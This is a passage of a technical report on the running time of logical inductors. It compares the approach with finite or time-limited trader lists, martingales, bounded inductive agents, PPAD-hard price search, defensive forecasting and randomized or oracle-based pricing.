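The total is N^C steps for some constant C, or n^(C log log n), which is barely superpolynomial. So the claim holds if the deductive process is slow, the budgets double, and Budgeter has these two changes. The reasoner would still be impractical, since with C = 3 it would take about 5 × 10⁷⁷ steps on day 1,000,000.

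The table shows the bounds for both notations. The upper bounds assume the changes above, and the constant C may differ between entries.

| Notation for trading rules | Time every logical inductor needs | Time one would need if P = NP | Time with brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas written out in full | More than nᶜ for every c, on all but finitely many days | At most N^C | At most 2^(N^C) |
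| Reusable variables, as in the 2016 paper | The same, and more than 2^(nᵈ) for every d on infinitely many days | At most 2^(N^C) | At most 2^(2^(N^C)) |

The upper bounds in the second row come from writing out every rule in full, which can make the rules exponentially longer, and then using the methods from the first row.

If P = NP, the bounds in the first row are about as close as they can be. There would be no fastest inductor, because a slower-growing time-sharing total would always give a faster one.

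In 2011, Aaronson described P versus NP as open and reported that essentially all complexity theorists assumed that P and NP differ. If P and NP do differ, this method fails, but its failure would not rule out a barely superpolynomial inductor. The criterion does not require a reasoner to solve every budget or price problem exactly, so a different design might avoid the hard cases.

Logical induction would also be less useful if P = NP. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which Gödel told John von Neumann that a fast method for finding proofs of a given length could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Such a method exists if P = NP, so a reasoner could then look for a proof of moderate length instead of estimating whether there is one.

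### Where the proof fails

The proof works only if the theory can describe the reasoner's program. In a very simple theory, a logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Suppose the language has only ten prime sentences and the deductive process settles all of them on day 1. Only one assignment of truth values is plausible from then on, and the reasoner can price every sentence at its truth value under that assignment. Every trade is worth zero, so no trader makes a profit.

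Many other weak theories still rule out polynomial-time prices, for a different reason. Suppose the language contains infinitely many sentences b₁, b₂, b₃, … about which the theory proves nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the bits of a webcam image as possible prime sentences. A program can then build a pattern one bit at a time. On day n, it extends the pattern with either bₙ or ¬bₙ, whichever gives the extended pattern the lower price. If the prices take polynomial time to compute, the program also runs in polynomial time.

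Exactly one of the two extensions is true whenever the old pattern is, so a logical inductor learns to give them prices that add up to roughly the old pattern's price. The chosen extension's price is therefore at most about half the old pattern's. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of a computable, consistent pattern never falls below some positive number, however long the pattern grows. Their theorems also imply that the old and new patterns' prices on day n both approach the same positive value. This contradicts the new price being at most about half the old one, so the prices cannot be computed in polynomial time. The same argument, with computability in place of polynomial time, shows that Solomonoff's mixture cannot be computed.

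Both proofs apply to a reasoner of any design, including one that doesn't simulate traders. (According to *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, any logical inductor can still be represented as a market of traders with exactly the same prices.) Keeping the reasoner's program secret does not help, because the criterion covers every e.c. trader, including those that happen to contain the program.

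The proof assumes that the prices are fixed numbers. If the reasoner drew them at random, a trader could run the same program and get different prices. Svozil gives a simple example of how this can protect a market: if independent fair coin tosses decide whether the price rises or falls by a fixed percentage, every trader with a finite average gain has an expected profit of zero by any fixed date. Generating such prices takes almost no computation, although prices for logical sentences must also respond to the theorems that appear.

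The gap can be much smaller if the traders have a fixed time limit instead of any polynomial running time. Suppose each trader may take at most about n⁴ steps. The betting trader must run the reasoner for each of the first n days to replay its history, so it can allow only about n³ steps per day. The proof then shows only that the reasoner must take more than about n³ steps on almost every day. It does not rule out a reasoner that takes n⁶ steps.

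## Weaker demands that can be met efficiently

The trader that exploits a polynomial-time reasoner has to run the reasoner's own program. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the reasoner, and this trader runs in polynomial time. A polynomial-time reasoner might satisfy a weaker criterion that covers fewer traders and excludes this one.

### A finite list of traders

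Suppose LIA starts with N traders and never adds another. Running them takes at most N times as long as running the slowest one, so this step takes polynomial time.

The other steps do not become fast automatically. A single trader that bets on a new digit of pi every day still gives Budgeter 2ⁿ assignments to check by day n. The following restrictions, derived here, bring the whole algorithm down to polynomial time if the deductive process is also fast:

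- Each trader has at most one bet open, for at most one share of one sentence, and waits until the deductive process releases the sentence or its negation before it bets again. Budgeter then has only two cases to check per trader.
- No trader responds to prices more sharply than some fixed limit, and the reasoner stops any trader that has lost half its budget.
- MarketMaker lets the combined trader gain up to 1/n² dollars on day n instead of 2⁻ⁿ. These amounts add up to less than $1.65, so the total profit is still limited. But on day 1,000 the reasoner needs prices to about seven decimal places instead of about 300.

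The N traders bet on at most N sentences a day, so a brute-force search over a grid of prices tests at most a constant times n^(2N) price vectors on day n. If the combined trader trades at most one share of each of two sentences, and its trades change by no more than the prices do, about 4 trillion vectors are enough on day 1,000. With three sentences the number is about 3 × 10¹⁹, and 100 traders could require a search proportional to n²⁰⁰. The running time is polynomial, but the method is impractical without a better way to search.

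A finite list of traders gives much lower limits on profit. LIA has infinitely many traders, so it must give later ones ever smaller weights. With 100 traders, the reasoner can give each the same weight and a $2 budget. If one trader profits by V, the other 99 lose at most $198 and the group gains less than $1.65, so V is less than $200. This limit applies to every trader on the list that never risks as much as $1. In LIA, the limit for the hundredth such trader would be about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars.

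Kosoy and a critic of logical induction disagreed about how much of the theory still holds when the list of traders stops at N. The critic pointed out that the theorems assume a reasoner that withstands every e.c. trader. With a finite list, none of the theorems applies as stated, and someone has to work out again what withstanding the remaining traders guarantees. A finite list also keeps only some of the infinitely many properties that the full theory implies.

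Kosoy replied that each property depends on particular traders. The reasoner needs one trader to learn one sequence of theorems to within a given error. For an error of 10%, this trader could buy a full share of the next theorem whenever the price is 90 cents or less, and buy progressively less as the price rises to 91 cents, where it buys nothing. It gains at least 10 cents on every full share. With the $200 limit, it can buy fewer than 2,000 full shares, so the price eventually stays above 90 cents. If the list has no stricter trader for this sequence, the price could remain at 91 cents forever.

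Kosoy's answer works only for patterns that someone has chosen in advance, but the reason for listing every trader is to cover patterns that nobody thought of. A finite list can miss even basic patterns, such as that either φ or ¬φ must be true. In Garrabrant and colleagues' construction, MarketMaker sets a price of 0 for any sentence that the combined trader does not trade that day, so if no trader on the list ever bets on φ or ¬φ, both prices stay at 0.

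The critic also observed that LIA could stop adding traders after some astronomically large number. This would void every guarantee in the theory without changing any price that a person could live to see. This counts against the criterion more than against finite lists, because it shows that the guarantees alone don't constrain the prices anyone will use.

### Traders with a fixed time limit

The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time for traders "rather arbitrary". One alternative is to keep an infinite list of traders but give them all the same kind of time limit, such as linear time, where each trader takes at most some constant times n steps on day n.

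A reasoner that only has to defeat linear-time traders can, on day n, run the first log n machines on its list for n log n steps each. Every linear-time trader eventually gets enough time, because log n grows past both its position on the list and the constant in its running time. The total is about n × (log n)² steps, or 400 million on day 1,000,000. Time-sharing among all polynomial-time traders could take 8 × 10²⁵ steps that day.

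If P = NP and traders write out their formulas in full, the method in the previous section gives a reasoner that runs in polynomial time. Even if P and NP differ, the known lower bound for such traders does not rule out a polynomial-time reasoner.

The lower bound again comes from a trader that bets on χₙ, the sentence about its own price. To stay within linear time, the trader has to track its bets with little computation. It uses a program that counts its own steps as it searches for the theorem that settles the latest bet. If the program finds the theorem at step m, the trader makes its next bet on day m. On day n, the trader therefore runs the program for only n steps to find out whether to bet, and it never recomputes an old price.

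If the reasoner's program could compute the price of χₙ from scratch in linear time, the trader could too, and it would exploit the market. The same reasoning applies to limits such as n⁴. A reasoner that cannot be exploited by any trader running within such a limit must itself exceed that limit, but it may still run in polynomial time.

If trades can reuse variables, even linear-time traders can force the reasoner to publish extremely long prices. In linear time, a trader can write about n/log n lines of repeated squaring. By the argument in the previous section, the reasoner must then publish prices with roughly 2^(n/log n) digits on infinitely many days. On day 1,000 this would be about 10³⁰ digits. A polynomial-time reasoner therefore requires restricting the notation for trades as well as the traders' running time.

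The exponent in the traders' time limit matters less than it seems to, because a market that withstands linear-time traders can be turned into one that withstands traders with a larger exponent. Suppose a reasoner withstands all linear-time traders and takes m³ steps on day m. If we keep only the prices from days 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and renumber these days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, a trader that takes n⁴ steps on the new day n takes linear time by the old numbering. If it exploited the new market, a linear-time trader could exploit the old one by trading only on the days that were kept. The new market therefore withstands all n⁴-time traders, and the reasoner takes n¹² steps to price its day n. In both markets, the reasoner's time is about the cube of the traders' limit.

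For the same reason, a lower limit on traders' running time delays learning but does not prevent it. Suppose it takes n² steps to write down the nth theorem of some sequence. A linear-time trader cannot write it down on day n, so the reasoner may misprice it that day. By day n², linear time is enough, so the price of the nth theorem on day n² approaches 1 as n grows.

A strictly linear limit also excludes some of the traders in the 2016 proofs. The trader used to prove convergence writes 3n + 2 equations, whose variables include day numbers of up to log n digits. Writing them takes about n log n steps, so this trader needs a slightly higher limit, such as n².

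### One bettor that does as well as all the others

Fixed time limits have a longer history in the theory of randomness, which studies bets on the bits of an infinite sequence. The bettor starts with at most $1 and stakes part of its money on the next bit at even odds. A *martingale* is the function d that gives the bettor's money d(w) after the bits w. Even odds mean that

2 × d(w) = d(w0) + d(w1)

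where w0 and w1 are w followed by a 0 or a 1. The martingale succeeds on a sequence if the bettor's money has no upper limit along it. A sequence is polynomial-time random if no polynomial-time martingale succeeds on it.

Nandakumar, S and Tiwari (2026), in *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems*, give the exact cost of combining all martingales with a given time limit, in a lemma that they credit to Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn. Let t(n) be any time limit that a program can itself compute in about t(n) steps. Then there is a martingale that runs in time

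t(n) × n × log n

and succeeds on every sequence on which any t(n)-time martingale succeeds. For a limit of nᵏ, the combined martingale takes n^(k+1) × log n steps, which is still polynomial.

The construction resembles LIA's combined trader. Machine i joins at bit 2ⁱ with 2⁻ⁱ dollars, so 9 machines are betting at bit 1,000 and 19 at bit 1,000,000. If a machine exceeds the time limit or breaks the rule of even odds, the combined bettor freezes that machine's money at the last valid amount. Machine 10, for example, joins at bit 1,024 with 1/1,024 of a dollar. If it later multiplies its money by a million, the combined bettor has at least $976, because the other machines' balances can't fall below zero.

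At bit n = 1,000,000, the combined martingale takes about 20 million times as long as the limit for one machine, a factor of n log n. The log n comes from the number of machines. The n comes from having to work out the martingale's money from scratch for any string, which means checking every machine on the whole history. A bettor that kept its records from one bit to the next would check only the latest bets, leaving a factor of about log n (this report's own observation).

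No polynomial-time martingale can do as well as all the others. As with the speed priors, a fast program can always choose the bit that the martingale does not favour, and another polynomial-time martingale can predict that program's output. Nandakumar and colleagues show that a martingale can do as well as all the polynomial-time ones under any superpolynomial time limit, however slowly the limit grows, as long as a program can compute the limit quickly enough. They call all such limits "quasi-polynomial", a term that usually has a narrower meaning in complexity theory. A total of n^(log log n) steps, as in the time-sharing version of LIA, would be enough.

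Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Xizhong (1994), in *Resource Bounded Randomness and Weakly Complete Problems*, concentrate on time limits of the form nᶜ, which they consider adequate for studying problems solvable in time 2ᵏⁿ for some constant k. A fixed exponent is therefore a normal choice in this field.

The lemma establishes how much computation it takes to run and combine the bettors, but bets on bits also avoid LIA's two most computationally demanding steps. Each bet settles as soon as the next bit appears, so the bettor's money is a known number, whereas the value of a LIA trader's holdings can differ between plausible worlds. The odds are also fixed, so there is no need to search for prices. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (Moser, 2010) uses martingales in a proof about data compression because they are easier to add together than compression programs are. LIA's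 traders are also easy to add together, but their sum depends on the prices.

### Agents that choose instead of pricing

The boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses by following their recommendations, also avoid both steps. In each round t, the agent estimates the reward, between 0 and 1, that it will get from its choice. The agent must meet two conditions.

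The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If its estimates are e₁, e₂, … and its rewards are r₁, r₂, …, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must approach 0 or stay below it as T grows.

The agent must also keep testing the hypotheses it rejects, which are those that promise more than its own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must test that hypothesis infinitely often, and the hypothesis's total shortfall in these tests must grow without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

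Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. The hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets.

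For example, suppose hypothesis 1 promises 0.6 and always delivers it, while hypothesis 2 promises 0.9 but delivers only 0.3. In round 1,000, hypothesis 2 has 0.7 in its account, so it bids 0.7 and wins. It pays 0.7, receives 0.3, and has 0.3 left. Hypothesis 1 has enough money to bid 0.6, so it wins the following rounds.

One allowance that works gives hypothesis i 1/(t × i²) in round t, starting after round i. Hypothesis 2 then receives 1/(4t) in round t and has enough to outbid 0.6 by about round 3,300. It wins once, falls back to about 0.3, and wins again around round 11,000. The agent never stops testing the hypothesis, but it does so less and less often.

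The allowances also limit the agent's errors. No account that has ever held money falls below zero, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the sum of the allowances paid out. With the allowance above, this total is at most about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds (an average of 0.012 per round) and 23.7 after a million (0.00002 per round).

The running time depends on a limit g(t) for the hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis takes at most a constant times g(t) steps in round t, and a program can list all the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can then meet both conditions in at most a constant times

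g(t) × q(t)

steps. Here q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, if a program can compute it within the hypotheses' time limit. (They also require g to grow at least as fast as log t.) The overhead is therefore q(t), apart from a constant. If q(t) is log log t, for instance, it is only about 4 in round 1,000,000.

This low overhead slows learning. The agent keeps q small by admitting new hypotheses slowly, because q must be at least the number of active hypotheses multiplied by the largest constant in their running times. With q(t) = log log t, hypothesis 20 cannot join until round 2^(2²⁰), a number with more than 300,000 digits. With q(t) = log t, it can join around round 1,000,000, when the overhead is about 20.

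The overhead cannot be a constant factor. If the agent ran within a constant times g(t), some hypothesis on the list could calculate the agent's choice in every round, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow these recommendations, so it would never test the hypothesis and could not meet the second condition. Oesterheld and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent infinitely often has at least two options and an estimate below 1.

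The paper states its theorems for running-time limits of the form g(t). A limit of this form cannot describe the set of all polynomial-time hypotheses, but the paper says that the results extend to more general classes. By the same proof, an agent that covers all polynomial-time hypotheses cannot itself run in polynomial time, so the low overhead requires a fixed limit on the hypotheses' running time.

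In the auction, each hypothesis bids a number rather than a formula that depends on the agent's estimate, so the agent only has to find the largest of a few numbers and doesn't need to compute a fixed point. The reward arrives before the next round, so every account holds a definite amount and the agent doesn't need to check plausible worlds.

One counterpart here to sentences like χₙ is a choice between option a₀, which always pays 1/2, and option a₁, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses a₁ gets 0, so a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1 loses its whole bid whenever it wins. The agent learns to choose a₀ almost always and to expect at least 1/2. Unlike LIA, it never has to find a price that balances the bets on a claim about itself.

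Some of the guarantees resemble those of logical induction. Suppose there is a fast way to find, in every round, an option that pays at least Lₜ, where Lₜ is also quick to calculate. Then the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ in the long run. The agent can also learn to treat unpredictable facts as random. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a payment xₜ and the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, and cannot predict these digits better than chance. It then learns to take the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the payment when xₜ is above 1/2.

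Unlike a logical inductor, the agent does not assign a probability to every sentence. In each round, its estimate applies only to the option it chooses, so its views on φ, ¬φ and "φ or ψ" need not be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion would imply such coherence. The agent also aims only at the current round's reward and ignores effects on later rounds.

The need for immediate rewards is just as restrictive. Someone has to compute the 2ᵗ-th digit of pi to reward the agent, and the running-time theorem excludes that work. A logical inductor, by contrast, can price a sentence whose proof appears 10¹⁰⁰ days later, or never. Its traders hold bets that stay open that long, which is why LIA has to consider plausible worlds.

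### Fast traders on a narrow subject

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that a good method should have. They designed LIA for two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders, and ten others follow from these. Efficiency does not follow, and neither does a related property that they trace to the statistician L. J. Savage, who in 1967 asked for a probability theory that accounts for the resources that thinking uses. A reasoner with this property would concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision and use only as much computation as the decision requires, whereas LIA spends its time on whatever sentences its traders bet on.

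The suggested practical version combines several of the restrictions above by limiting traders to a narrow subject and to constant or linear running time. If constant-time traders can refer to today's price without writing out the day number, they can still enforce relations among a fixed set of sentences, such as φ and ¬φ. Linear-time traders can follow a sequence with a new sentence every day.

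The results then depend on which traders the designer includes. Kosoy suggested choosing and ordering them to suit the subject. The critic compared LIA's arbitrary list with structural risk minimization, a statistical method that tries simple classes of models before complex ones. That method would eventually reach the best class in any order, but in practice it needs a good order to succeed with limited data.

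Running the traders would take very little time. If 100 traders each take 10n steps on day n, together they take 10 million steps on day 10,000, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. The price search would probably take most of the time.

No published experiment seems to have tried this suggestion and measured its running time. The sample run of Monastic Academy's Python program stops after two updates, too few to show how the running time grows.

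## Cheaper ways to set the prices

LIA could spend most of its time searching blindly for prices, even against a few fast traders. A faster method would have to use the combined trader's formula to decide where to search. Probably no fast method works for every formula, but fast methods exist for some kinds of traders, and for reasoners that draw their prices at random.

### Fixed points and the class PPAD

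Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist without showing how to find them. Complexity theorists measure how hard such searches are by comparing them with a puzzle called End-of-Line. The puzzle uses a network of up to 2ⁿ points, each with at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. One short program returns the point after any given point, and another returns the point before it. Given a point where a line of arrows starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Such a point always exists because the given line must end somewhere, but the line may pass through almost all 2ⁿ points first.

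The class *PPAD* contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can translate into this puzzle. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in PPAD. Finding a *Nash equilibrium* of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, is PPAD-hard. According to *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023), it is a common belief that polynomial-time programs cannot solve every problem in PPAD. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that finding approximate fixed points is also PPAD-hard, even when the accuracy is fixed and the functions change no faster than some fixed rate.

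MarketMaker's own task is PPAD-hard, by the following argument, derived here. Suppose the combined trader buys Tᵢ(p) shares of sentence i at prices p. On day n, MarketMaker needs prices at which

T₁(p) × (W₁ − p₁) + … + Tₘ(p) × (Wₘ − pₘ) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ

in every world W, where Wᵢ is 1 if sentence i is true and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call a condition of this form a *variational inequality*. *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities* (2026) states that the problem is PPAD-hard at a fixed accuracy even if every trade is linear in the prices, such as 0.3 + 0.2 × p₁ − 0.5 × p₂. That version limits the gain on each sentence separately, which is easier than limiting the total. Traders can write linear formulas, so a method that quickly found prices for every possible combined trader would solve every problem in PPAD.

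MarketMaker as written is even worse, because it only tries prices and checks the resulting trades. *The Mystery Deepens* (2026) notes that, for Brouwer fixed points in general, such methods need exponentially many trials in the worst case. This bound does not rest on any unproved assumption.

PPAD-hardness alone would allow an algorithm that takes barely superpolynomial time, but a stronger assumption, PPAD-ETH, rules this out. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) assumes that End-of-Line takes about 2ⁿ steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where n is the combined length of the two programs. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a subexponential algorithm that counts the solutions of logical formulas. It also reported a computer-checked proof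 of a weaker but still subexponential bound. A formula can express the condition that a point is the end of a line, so any such algorithm also solves End-of-Line in subexponential time. PPAD-ETH can still hold if the saving is no larger than those logarithmic factors. OpenAI's algorithm does not speed up any practical search. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

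None of this proves that logical inductors must spend a long time finding prices. PPAD-hardness concerns the hardest formulas of each length, whereas LIA only has to find prices for one particular combined trader each day. To get a lower bound for LIA, someone would have to show that a polynomial-time trader can write a hard formula day after day, and that the other traders in the sum don't make the combined formula easier. A logical inductor other than LIA could also miss MarketMaker's target, as long as no trader with limited losses made an unlimited profit.

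### Calibrated forecasts and Nash equilibria

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. *Weak calibration* is a smoother version, which splits forecasts between neighbouring groups. For instance, if the groups are at 40% and 50%, a 43% forecast counts 70% towards the first and 30% towards the second.

In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) consider forecasts with precision ε of an event with d possible outcomes. They prove that if a forecaster could achieve a small weak calibration error in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, a fast randomized program could solve every problem in PPAD.

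Their proof uses the forecaster to play a two-player game. In each round, the forecaster predicts both players' moves, and each player draws a move that is close to a best response to the forecast for the other. Calibration makes the forecasts match the frequencies of the moves that follow them. Since those moves are themselves responses to the forecasts, a forecast from a randomly chosen round is probably close to a best response to itself, and therefore close to a Nash equilibrium. The error in the equilibrium includes a term of 22 × d × ε^(1/3), where d is now the number of moves each player has. With ten moves, ε must be about 10⁻¹⁰ to bring this term down to 0.1.

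This result applies to a task similar to logical induction, not to logical induction itself. A logical inductor's prices are deterministic, like Hazan and Kakade's forecasts, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices are calibrated in a limiting sense. But the proof about games requires the error to become small within a polynomial number of rounds, while the logical induction criterion sets no deadline. A reasoner that also had to learn within a polynomial number of days could face this obstacle.

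### Bets on logical combinations

Automated prediction markets often set prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule. This rule gives each possible world a weight that grows exponentially with the number of shares that would pay out in that world. The price of a sentence is the fraction of the total weight on worlds where the sentence is true.

Chen and co-authors showed in 2008 that computing these prices is #P-hard, even if traders can bet only on combinations of two events, such as "a or b". #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to a condition, when each solution is easy to check.

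Prices can be used to count the worlds that satisfy a list of conditions. Suppose traders have bought a great many shares of "a or b" and of "b or c". Nearly all the weight is spread evenly over the worlds where both statements are true. b is true in four of these five worlds, so its price is 80 cents. If someone buys b heavily, the price of a becomes 50 cents, and if someone then buys a heavily, the price of c is 50 cents too. The probability of the world where all three are true is therefore 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/5. Since the worlds are equally likely, there must be five of them. With 1,000 events, the same method would count the solutions to a list of conditions that nobody could count by hand.

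This hardness does not carry over to logical inductors. The scoring rule requires the exact average over all worlds, but the criterion allows any prices that traders can't exploit. When each condition involves two events, finding one possible world is easy, even though counting them all is hard. For each event, a reasoner could find a possible world where it is true and one where it is false, if they exist, and set its prices by averaging over the worlds it found. With 1,000 events it would need at most 2,000 worlds, and no bet at these prices could win in every possible world. The criterion requires more than this in the long run, but never the scoring rule's average. When each condition involves three events, even finding one possible world is as hard as the satisfiability problem, which Budgeter already has to solve.

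### One sentence at a time

The hard problems all involve many sentences or many outcomes. Prices are easy to find for a single sentence and a continuous trader. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes how to find them when forecasting one yes-or-no event.

The algorithm first checks a price of $1, which is suitable if the trader would buy there, and then a price of $0, which is suitable if the trader would sell there. If neither is suitable, the trader buys at $0 and sells at $1, so a suitable price lies in between. The algorithm then tries the midpoint. If the trader buys there, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and if the trader sells, it continues in the lower half.

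LIA had to test about 100,000 fractions on day 20 against the trader that buys 1/2 − p² shares, even when it tried them in order of denominator. Bisection tries 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and its 16th midpoint, 46,341/65,536, limits the trader's gain to a millionth of a dollar. A trader that responds more sharply to prices requires more halvings, but the number of halvings grows only with the number of digits the price needs.

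Adding traders does not change the number of halvings, because a sum of continuous trades is still continuous. With two sentences, however, the method can no longer discard half of the range, because a change in the price of one sentence can change the trade in the other.

### One formula for infinitely many bettors

LIA runs its traders one by one. *Defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, can defend against some infinite families of bettors without running any of them. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) describes the method as choosing probabilities that stop continuous betting strategies from increasing their capital.

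Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability pₜ for a yes-or-no event in each round t and then sees the outcome yₜ, which is 1 or 0. A *kernel* k(p, p′) is a formula that measures how closely related two forecasts are. In the kernel version of the method, the forecaster considers the function

S(p) = k(p, p₁) × (y₁ − p₁) + … + k(p, pₜ₋₁) × (yₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₁)

and uses bisection to find a forecast at which S(p) is zero. S is itself a bettor. It buys near forecasts that were too low in the past and sells near those that were too high. Apart from its scale, it is the bettor in the family that would have won the most so far. This connects the method with a standard rule in online learning, follow the regularized leader, and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) shows that defensive forecasting is a case of that rule.

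One kernel that Perdomo and Recht use is

k(p, p′) = ½ min(p, p′)² + ½ min(1 − p, 1 − p′)² + 5/6

Suppose the first forecast was 30% and the event happened, and the second was 80% and the event didn't happen. Then S(p) is zero at about p = 0.39, so the third forecast is about 39%.

The family for this kernel includes every bettor that buys between zero and one share and changes this amount no faster than the price changes. Perdomo and Recht's general bound implies that each of them gains at most about 1.63 × √T dollars in T rounds. In a million rounds, that is about $1,630, or less than a fifth of a cent per round. Bettors may also use other information, such as yesterday's weather, if the kernel compares it too. Adding two kernels gives a forecaster that limits the gains of both families.

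The running time depends on the kernel. If d numbers are enough to describe each situation, the forecaster can keep running totals, and each round takes about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a general kernel, the forecaster has to go through all the earlier rounds. In round 1,000,000, a bisection with 20 halvings would then take about 20 million kernel evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

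The method does not give a logical inductor. Each outcome arrives before the next forecast, so the forecaster never has to consider plausible worlds. The bound also lets a bettor's total profit grow forever, though more and more slowly.

A fast kernel also cannot cover all polynomial-time bettors, for the same reason that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. If each event happened exactly when its forecast was below 50%, a bettor that computed the forecasts in advance would win at least 50 cents every round, so its total winnings over T rounds would eventually exceed any constant multiple of √T.

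### Drawing the prices at random

A fixed list of prices has to prevent every gain by itself. Setting prices is much easier if the reasoner publishes a probability distribution over lists of prices, draws one list from it, and limits only the traders' expected gain. A trader's rule may depend on the prices drawn, but the truth of a sentence must not depend on them.

Suppose a trader buys one share when the price is below 60 cents and sells one when it is 60 cents or above. Any fixed price lets the trader profit either if the sentence is true or if it is false, but a random price can keep its expected gain small. If the reasoner sets the price at 59.99 cents or 60 cents, each with probability 1/2, the trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. Its expected gain is half the difference, or 0.005 cents, whether or not the sentence is true.

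With many sentences, one can treat the problem as a game in which the reasoner picks prices and an opponent picks which sentences are true. If the reasoner knew how likely the opponent was to make each sentence true, it could use those probabilities as prices, and every trade would have an expected gain of zero. The minimax theorem then implies that some random choice of prices works without this knowledge, with an arbitrarily small error.

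Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, prove that a program can find such a distribution quickly for any number of sentences, even if the trades are not continuous. A simple method resembles the adjustment in Brouwer's theorem:

1. Start from any prices. Raise a sentence's price slightly if the trader buys it and lower it slightly if the trader sells it.
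2. Repeat this many times and record the prices at each step.
3. Draw one of the recorded lists at random.

The prices may cycle forever without reaching a fixed point, but the expected gain still shrinks as the list of records grows. Ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, the method needs about 1/ε² steps to reduce the gain to ε, or about a trillion steps for MarketMaker's day-20 target of 2⁻²⁰. Zhang and colleagues also give a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of sentences and in log(1/ε), so the day-n target of 2⁻ⁿ adds only a factor polynomial in n.

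*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) combines random forecasts with kernels to predict many quantities at once, such as the rainfall in all 50 US states. The method reaches an average error of ε in a total time of about 1/ε² when a moderate number of features describes the family, and at most about 1/ε⁴ otherwise. Both figures omit logarithmic factors and a factor polynomial in the number of quantities. If the forecasts were not random, each round could require solving a PPAD-hard problem.

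Random forecasts also make calibration easier to compute, but they can take a very long time to become calibrated. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives a method for forecasting d yes-or-no events at a time, such as rain in each of d cities. After each round, the forecaster stores an average of all past outcomes, with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the latest to the earliest. If it rained in a city on the first and third days but not the second, the average is 18/23, or about 78%. The next forecast is chosen at random from the stored averages, with the same declining weights, so the forecaster never has to look for a fixed point.

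This takes d^(O(1/ε)) rounds, where earlier methods needed (1/ε)^(O(d)). For d = 1,000 cities and an error of ε = 0.1, that reduces the number of rounds from about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10³⁰, if the unknown constants in the exponents are 1. For a single event with d outcomes, *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that a number of rounds polynomial in d is enough at any fixed accuracy, with little computation in each round, but is not enough if the error has to shrink in proportion to a power of 1/d.

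Choosing a logical inductor's prices at random would remove one lower bound but leave another in place (both arguments are derived here). The trader that uses repeated squaring forces fixed prices to have 2ⁿ digits, because it switches from buying to selling within an extremely narrow range. Setting the price to one of two short fractions, one on each side of this range, with probability 1/2 each, would keep the trader's expected gain small.

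The polynomial lower bound still holds if the reasoner writes out its distribution over prices, as the fast methods do. The argument uses the sentence "the average of this sentence's possible prices on day n is below 0.5" in place of χₙ. If the distribution takes polynomial time to compute, a trader can compute the average and bet on this sentence as it would on χₙ, for an expected gain of at least 50 cents.

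Random prices don't make Budgeter faster either, since it must still check which worlds are plausible. The traders' actual profits would also depend on luck, so someone would have to restate the criterion in terms of expected profit and check which of the 2016 theorems still hold.

### A market that consults an oracle about itself

Bounded oracle induction also relies on random choices, but it uses its oracle to find a fixed point. The oracle is *reflective*, which means the programs in its queries may call the same oracle. A program can therefore query the oracle about its own probabilities.

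Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the program would always output 0, and if it were below 1/2, the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is 1/2, so the oracle must return yes half the time.

The market uses this ability to refer to its own distribution. On day t, it produces a random string of l(t) bits, which stand for the truth values of l(t) sentences. The price of a sentence is the probability that its bit is 1. The market draws the string as follows:

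1. With probability 2^(−t−3), it flips a fair coin for every bit and stops. This gives every string some chance of appearing.
2. Otherwise, it draws a budget and a trader at random, reading f(t) random bits as the trader's program.
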